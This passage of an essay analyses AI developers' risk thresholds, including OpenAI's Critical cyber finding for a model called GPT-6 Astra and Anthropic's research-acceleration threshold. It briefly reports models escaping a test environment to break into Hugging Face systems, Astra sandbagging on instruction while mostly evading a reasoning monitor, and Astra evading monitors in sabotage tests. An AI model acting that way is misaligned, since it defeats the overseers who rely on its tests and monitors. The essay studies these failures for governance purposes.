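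The framework fixed the criteria and some of the actions, but it did not specify which tests to use or what scores would count as Critical. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the verdict also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's cutoffs for biology, which are based on how well human experts did on the four tests Astra took. Astra refused to answer some questions for safety reasons, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

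| Test for High capability in biology | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the cutoff on two of the four tests without the adjustment and on three with it. OpenAI had used the same adjustment for earlier models, and the adjustment can only make a model look more dangerous. The cutoffs were still not enough to determine the classification, because someone had to decide what three passes out of four meant. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, which was an easy decision because it had already treated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same way.

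OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in words and published no numerical cutoff. It had also retired the tests it used for High, because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. It therefore assessed Astra using mostly new tests and its own interpretation of the definition.

The framework was vaguest about safeguards. Its examples of sufficient protection covered only the High threshold, and even for High the standard was to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this "super vague" and objected that the phrase would fit any level of danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when it tested Astra.

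### From doubt to release in four weeks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that other models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold and says it will revise the framework |
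| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted quickly on its first doubts. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

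At release, most users got a version that refused much advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get the strongest functions first, and that OpenAI would then extend access to others doing defensive work.

### Room to reach the other verdict

The main evidence for the September finding came from OpenAI's own specialists, who asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. OpenAI also reported large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on automated tests. It warned that a perfect score on one test might partly reflect flaws the model had seen in training, and built a newer version of that test to check.

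A company that wanted to avoid this finding could still have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold. The definition requires success against "many" well-defended critical systems, but the specialists' main tests covered two targets. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra independently, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

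OpenAI's decision is reasonable, because what Astra did in the two expert tests closely matches the first part of the definition. The words "many" and "hardened" left room for the kind of elastic justification that Hsee studied, but OpenAI did not use them to reach the more convenient conclusion that Astra fell short of the threshold.

The finding is also more secure than a finding that a model lacks a capability, because a model can fail a test on purpose but cannot fake an attack that works. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose and hide this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions in an experiment, so this result does not show that it would do the same unprompted. The risk of deliberate failure matters more for OpenAI's finding that Astra was below High at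 speeding up AI research.

### How much the threshold cost OpenAI

The framework may have forced OpenAI to accept an unwelcome finding and real sacrifices, but the Hugging Face incident had given the company another strong reason to slow down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's abilities. Its statements make it possible to trace some of the sacrifices to either the framework or the incident.

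| What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 | Stricter safety and security requirements, after both developments |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Astra's possible Critical capability |
| Monitored Astra whenever it used tools, not only in training and tests | Astra's possible Critical capability |
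| Restricted the strongest cyber functions | Astra's increased cyber capability |

The two-week pause, which got much of the attention, is therefore weak evidence that a threshold affects decisions. A few days before the August 7 statement, OpenAI staff had also said at a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

The last three rows are better evidence. On August 18, a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related projects were still waiting to meet the new security rules. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. It had already begun requiring monitoring for training and testing its more capable models with tools, so the threshold finding accounts for only part of that extra computing power.

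The incident also exposed a weakness in tying safeguards to capability estimates. The model that escaped was not Astra, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says nobody was monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

Some of OpenAI's interests favoured delaying the release. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Saying that a model is dangerously good at something can also advertise the model. These motives do not mean the finding was insincere, but they make it less clear that OpenAI acted against its interests on balance.

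### Whether the finding could have stopped the release

On the other reading, the finding was easy to make because it did not prevent a launch. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, and released the model two days later. By then it had already paid for most of the new protections, so deciding that Astra was Critical had few consequences beyond those of remaining unsure.

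This objection is strong for September 1 but weaker for August 7, when OpenAI paused work without knowing how long the safeguards would take and while a rival had no plans to stop. The release came 27 days later. Nobody outside the company can say how much of those 27 days was delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

The decision about safeguards may have been the most convenient one for OpenAI. In its framework, OpenAI says it will set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say what score Astra needed to pass. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company would have held the model back if it had scored 80%.

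OpenAI also relied on monitoring to catch harmful actions by the model itself, but admitted that its monitoring had become less reliable. In *Safety overview* (2026), it disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to attempt sabotage. However, Astra respected security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that a model that shows no failures in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

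It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. On August 7 it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. It could argue that the duty to halt began only once it was sure Astra met the threshold, or that the new rules specified the required safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided how the rule applied, after the model existed and while it was preparing a launch.

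Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. Axios reported that she judged it by whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than by its length. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour.

### The preparedness team and the promised revision

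On August 17 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report, and that both sides agree senior staff now handle the risks by subject.

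The framework assigns formal duties to the advisory group and to company leaders, so reorganizing the team would not in itself have broken its rules. But the group depends on other staff for its evidence, and the framework does little to protect their independence. If the report is right, the new arrangement still produced an unwelcome warning about Astra within days.

OpenAI's promise to revise the framework is a more direct reason for suspicion, because it came after the first doubts and before the final verdict. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite, while OpenAI said it would "evolve" the document to cover safeguards across training and release. However, OpenAI judged Astra by the April 2025 definition of Critical, worded almost identically, so it did not change that threshold to get the answer it wanted.

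OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a separate document about legal requirements and left the Preparedness Framework in place. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release. Unless OpenAI publishes a revision first, it will judge the next model that may be Critical by a framework that does not specify what safeguards that level requires.

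## Which findings carry over to AI risk thresholds

Most of the evidence on advance criteria comes from fields where people made many similar decisions and could later see how they turned out. OpenAI and Anthropic have made only a few threshold decisions, and nobody knows whether any of them was wrong. Findings that depend on a long record of decisions and outcomes therefore apply less to AI than findings that don't.

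### How threshold calls differ from the earlier cases

| | Hiring | Medical trials | Bank supervision | Threshold calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Thousands | Thousands | Hundreds in one crisis | Few |
| Known outcomes | Yes, for people hired | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| How long a measure stays useful | Years | Decades | Decades | Often months |
| Who produces the evidence | The employer | The researchers, often with outside monitors | Mostly the bank | Mostly the developer |
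| Whether the thing measured can react | Candidates can prepare | A drug cannot | Banks can adjust their estimates | Models may underperform |
| Cost of wrongly passing | A poor employee | A useless or harmful treatment | Losses for the insurance fund | Possibly mass deaths |
| Cost of wrongly failing | A good employee lost | A good treatment lost | A sound bank restricted | Delay, and ground lost to competitors |

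The lack of known outcomes matters most. Suppose a company wrongly finds a model below a threshold, and each such mistake has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster. After 20 of these mistakes, the company would have an 82% chance of having seen no disaster (0.99²⁰), which it might take as proof of good judgment. A finding that a model is above a threshold is no easier to check, because the resulting safeguards may prevent the harm that would have confirmed it.

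The tests also become outdated quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected a well-known cybersecurity benchmark for setting thresholds because models already scored about 93% on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure too.

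Banks are the closest match to AI developers on incentives. But bank supervisors can look up what happened to hundreds of other banks with similar ratios, while an AI developer may hold evidence that outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but data on Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

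Models may also detect that they are being tested or underperform on purpose. METR therefore had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of either, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Naming the tests before seeing the results

Suppose a company has six independent tests of a dangerous ability, and it counts a model as below the threshold if at least two of three chosen tests give that result. The model is close to the threshold, so each test has a 50% chance of placing it below. If the company chooses its three tests before running them, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If it runs all six and then chooses three, it has an 89% chance of getting the two "below" results it needs to pass the model.

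More generally, if each test reads "below" with probability *p*, the chances of a pass are

three tests named first: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

three tests chosen afterwards: 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ − 6*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

The next table adds two models. One is well above the threshold, and each of its tests gives a "below" result 20% of the time. The other is well below the threshold, and each of its tests gives a "below" result 80% of the time.

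| How the company decides | Close to the line | Well above it | Well below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests named first | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Three named first, one replaced afterwards | 69% | 18% | 97% |
| Three tests chosen afterwards | 89% | 34% | over 99% |
| All six tests count, and four must say "below" | 34% | 2% | 90% |

Choosing the three tests after seeing the results more than triples the chance that a dangerous model passes. Replacing just one test nearly doubles it, and a company can usually find a respectable reason to replace one, such as a software fault. Choosing afterwards also passes more safe models, but a company can use all its evidence without choosing afterwards. A rule that counts all six tests (last row) passes as many safe models as naming three in advance, and far fewer dangerous ones.

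Real tests are seldom independent. Suppose that half the time all six tests give the same reading, perhaps because they share a flaw, and the rest of the time they are independent. A model well above the threshold then passes 15% of the time if the company names three tests in advance and 27% of the time if it chooses three afterwards. The shared flaw reduces the company's advantage from choosing afterwards, but it also makes such a model more likely to pass even when the tests are named in advance.

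We can do this arithmetic without knowing whether a test predicts harm. Simmons and colleagues found the same problem in psychology, and it arises in any field where people choose among results. The case for naming criteria and tests in advance therefore carries over to AI better than anything else in the earlier evidence.

Anthropic stopped naming its tests in its policy because its best ones changed too often. This is a good reason not to fix tests two years ahead, but a developer could register its tests separately for each model, a few weeks before the final tests, just as medical researchers register each trial shortly before it begins. The developer would still have seen how early versions of the model scored during training, much like the economists who registered their trials halfway through, so someone else should ideally choose some of the tests.

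A company can also commit to the wrong criterion. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research, it objected that the argument addressed full automation and missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before that point. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that standard risk management sets criteria at the planning stage, but that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus to base them on. A developer could allow for this by counting later tests only if they make the verdict stricter. That would bias the procedure towards caution, but it would let the developer take account of dangers nobody had foreseen.

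### Equal weights

Dawes found that equal weights predict almost as well as optimal weights if every measure is relevant and counts in the right direction. This may help a developer that has no outcome data for calculating weights, but his studies mostly concerned how people rank against one another, whereas a threshold decision compares one model with a fixed line.

A model that scores 40, 50 and 60 on three relevant tests averages 50, which is below a cutoff of 55. If the company adds an old test on which every recent model scores 98, the model's average rises to 62, above the cutoff, even though the old test would not change a ranking of recent models because it adds the same amount to each total. Similarly, a test so hard that every model scores 0 would lower the average. Equal weights therefore work for threshold decisions only if someone keeps removing tests that no longer distinguish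 between models, and then resets the cutoff.

Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine the tests. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network by tricking an employee and, independently, a 40% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If either is enough, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. If an attack requires both, the chance is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The average, 35%, is wrong in both cases. The right calculation depends on how an attack would work, which an AI company can settle before it tests the model. US banking law reflected a similar choice when it required banks to meet every capital limit.

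### Precise cutoffs

An employer can set a cutoff by checking how people with different scores performed on the job. No such record links a model's test scores to harm. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) still listed a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities among the organization's research aims.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem is more fundamental than missing data, because benchmark scores are roughly ordinal. If model A scores higher than model B, it is probably more able, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much more. A rise from 50 to 55 might reflect a trivial improvement or a dramatic one. On this view, a cutoff can separate higher scores from lower ones, but the score alone gives no reason to set it at 55 instead of 45 or 70.

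The 5% significance cutoff in medical research is as arbitrary as an AI risk threshold, and it has still been useful. But statisticians know the cutoff's false positive rate, whereas nobody can calculate how often a model with a given score will turn out to be dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which shows how much room for disagreement a numerical threshold can leave. METR studied the company's internal data between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The next table combines figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

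| Analysis | Pace of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

An analyst could use these figures to defend a verdict on either side of 2. The analyst could also choose a different baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund quote it, referred to the pace from 2018 to 2024. METR also attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this estimate was very uncertain.

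If Anthropic had fixed the benchmark, the models and the baseline in advance, only one of these estimates would have counted. That estimate's confidence interval would still have included 2, so Anthropic would also have needed a default for unclear results, such as the rule in its older policy that a model counted as over the threshold if there was doubt about whether it had crossed it.

### Proposals for auditable and quantified thresholds

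Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The company fixes the number of attempts, the computing budget and the test software beforehand. A model crosses the threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero.

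No model completed the whole attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, although Mythos had succeeded in only three of ten in an earlier evaluation. Ten attempts give an imprecise estimate of the true success rate, which after two successes could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Anterola and colleagues use the interval to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the verdict, but one still can. By their method, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end of the interval at about 0.3%, so the rule amounts to "at least one success". The verdict therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The computing budget matters too, because success kept rising with more computing power and showed no sign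 of levelling off. Fixing both in advance stops a company from choosing them to suit the result, but low values would still favour the company every time.

This threshold has a major advantage over most cutoffs because it marks the point at which models begin to do something they could not do before, so nobody has to say how much harm a given score implies. Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders could check it now but that nobody could enforce it. California, for instance, penalizes a company only for breaking its own framework. Such a law may even discourage precision, since a violation is harder to prove when a company writes "may consider" than when it writes "at least one success in fifty attempts".

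Others want thresholds based on estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of cyberattack as

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

and subtract what the harm would have been without AI. Their starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. From this they calculate that a company with a highly capable model would have to cut criminals' access to about 1.5% of what open public access would give them, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. But the starting estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm rises in proportion, the permitted access could be anywhere from 7.5% down to 0.75%. The other inputs are illustrative guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say themselves. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to propose any number.

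Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies' existing cyber thresholds had only weak links to evidence. They recommend Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities that analysts can update as they learn more. Critics outside the company could then see which assumption a verdict depends on and dispute that assumption instead of a general impression.

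Modeling an attack step by step would also give a company more numbers to adjust. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The whole attack then has a 33% chance of success. An analyst who put each step at 70% would get 17%. Each change looks reasonable on its own, but together they roughly halve the estimate. For now, such models seem more useful for deciding which tests to run than for setting a cutoff.

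Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a threshold for automated research at three times the normal pace of software progress, with an early warning at twice the normal pace. If the computing power needed to train a given model used to halve every 12 months, the threshold is crossed when it halves every four. An early warning is useful when the measure is uncertain, because a company can start preparing before it knows whether the threshold has been crossed. But Forethought concedes that if progress speeds up very suddenly, a company may have little time between the warning and the threshold.

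### Vague criteria and heavy consequences

People who have thought hard about these policies disagree about how much to fix in advance. Some fear that vague criteria invite motivated reasoning, while others fear that heavy automatic consequences distort the assessment. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes the second view but calls the first "fair as far as it goes".

Critics argued for firm commitments in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, the most important condition for a pause was always whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, which the policy never mentioned. Hsee's experiments on ambiguous evidence support the worry about vague commitments.

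The evidence from finance supports Karnofsky's side, because precise rules did not stop banks and rating agencies from influencing the numbers the rules depended on.

Karnofsky adds that a commitment directs effort to whatever it happens to specify. Anthropic's promise to protect its models from theft led it to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that it neglected many small improvements that would have made the company safer in general. People who think a requirement is unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

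Part of this disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm whether or not the model is dangerous, and a catastrophe does 100. A pause certain to prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%. If the pause would prevent only one catastrophe in 20, because competitors would soon release similar models, the chance must exceed 20%. Karnofsky thinks that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that stopping without strong evidence of danger would look like crying wolf. Someone who expects a pause to persuade governments or other companies to act should be willing to pause at a much lower chance of catastrophe.

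But this dispute is about what a company does after a verdict, and the company can change that without loosening its criteria or its choice of tests. The case for naming tests in advance is just as strong if the consequence is a published report instead of a pause. Karnofsky gives an example of how a mild consequence can work. After Anthropic published an explanation of its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to relax one were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

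However, mild consequences may not be enough to produce a candid verdict. Under version 3.0, crossing the research threshold mainly committed Anthropic to pursue goals already in its safety roadmap. In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report still said that AI had not sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

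The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the statement left out how close the decision was. This may have been ordinary simplification, or Anthropic may have had other reasons to avoid announcing that it had crossed the threshold, such as attention from regulators. One case is not enough to tell which, but it suggests that a company can still have reasons to prefer a "no" after the formal penalty is removed.

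### Separating the assessor from the consequence

A company could try to meet both concerns by fixing the criteria and tests in advance and having someone who loses nothing if the answer is "yes" apply them. Medical trials do something similar when an independent committee monitors the interim results. The experiment with executives and failing products also supports the idea, because bringing in a new decision maker worked best.

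METR's recent work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of this arrangement for AI. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. The outside assessors were thus more willing than Anthropic to say that a threshold had been crossed, on much the same evidence. They may simply have weighed it differently, but one would also expect a difference in this direction if Anthropic's interests affected its reading.

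The terms of this work have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their October review of another part of the same report, that Anthropic could veto publication and that they had relied entirely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and saw extensive internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

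The redactions did matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work, which is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of the evidence much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a particular verdict.

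METR also depends on Anthropic for access, and a developer that dislikes its assessors' verdicts can stop inviting them. The problem was worse for the rating agencies, because the companies they rated also paid them. An assessor who receives finished results can also be misled, because a developer that made little effort to get the best performance out of its model will produce reassuring scores. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how far METR could rely on the measurements. The answers made METR more confident, even though they came from the company it was assessing.

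*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which auditors have secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The higher levels would deal with selective evidence much better than a review of a finished report, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

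Companies could separate the roles better without waiting for new auditors. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would yield only 39%. Companies therefore have more good examples to follow in deciding who should judge a model than in deciding where to set risk thresholds.

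An assessor also needs enough time and authority to affect the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test models before release. The centre could not block a release, so it would have less reason to soften its findings to avoid conflict with a developer. But the proposal set a deadline after which a company could release its model even if the tests were unfinished. An understaffed centre would often miss the deadline, and a developer could make this more likely by supplying information late. A rule that kept the model in limited release until the tests were complete would give the developer a reason to cooperate, while still leaving the final decision to someone other than the tester.
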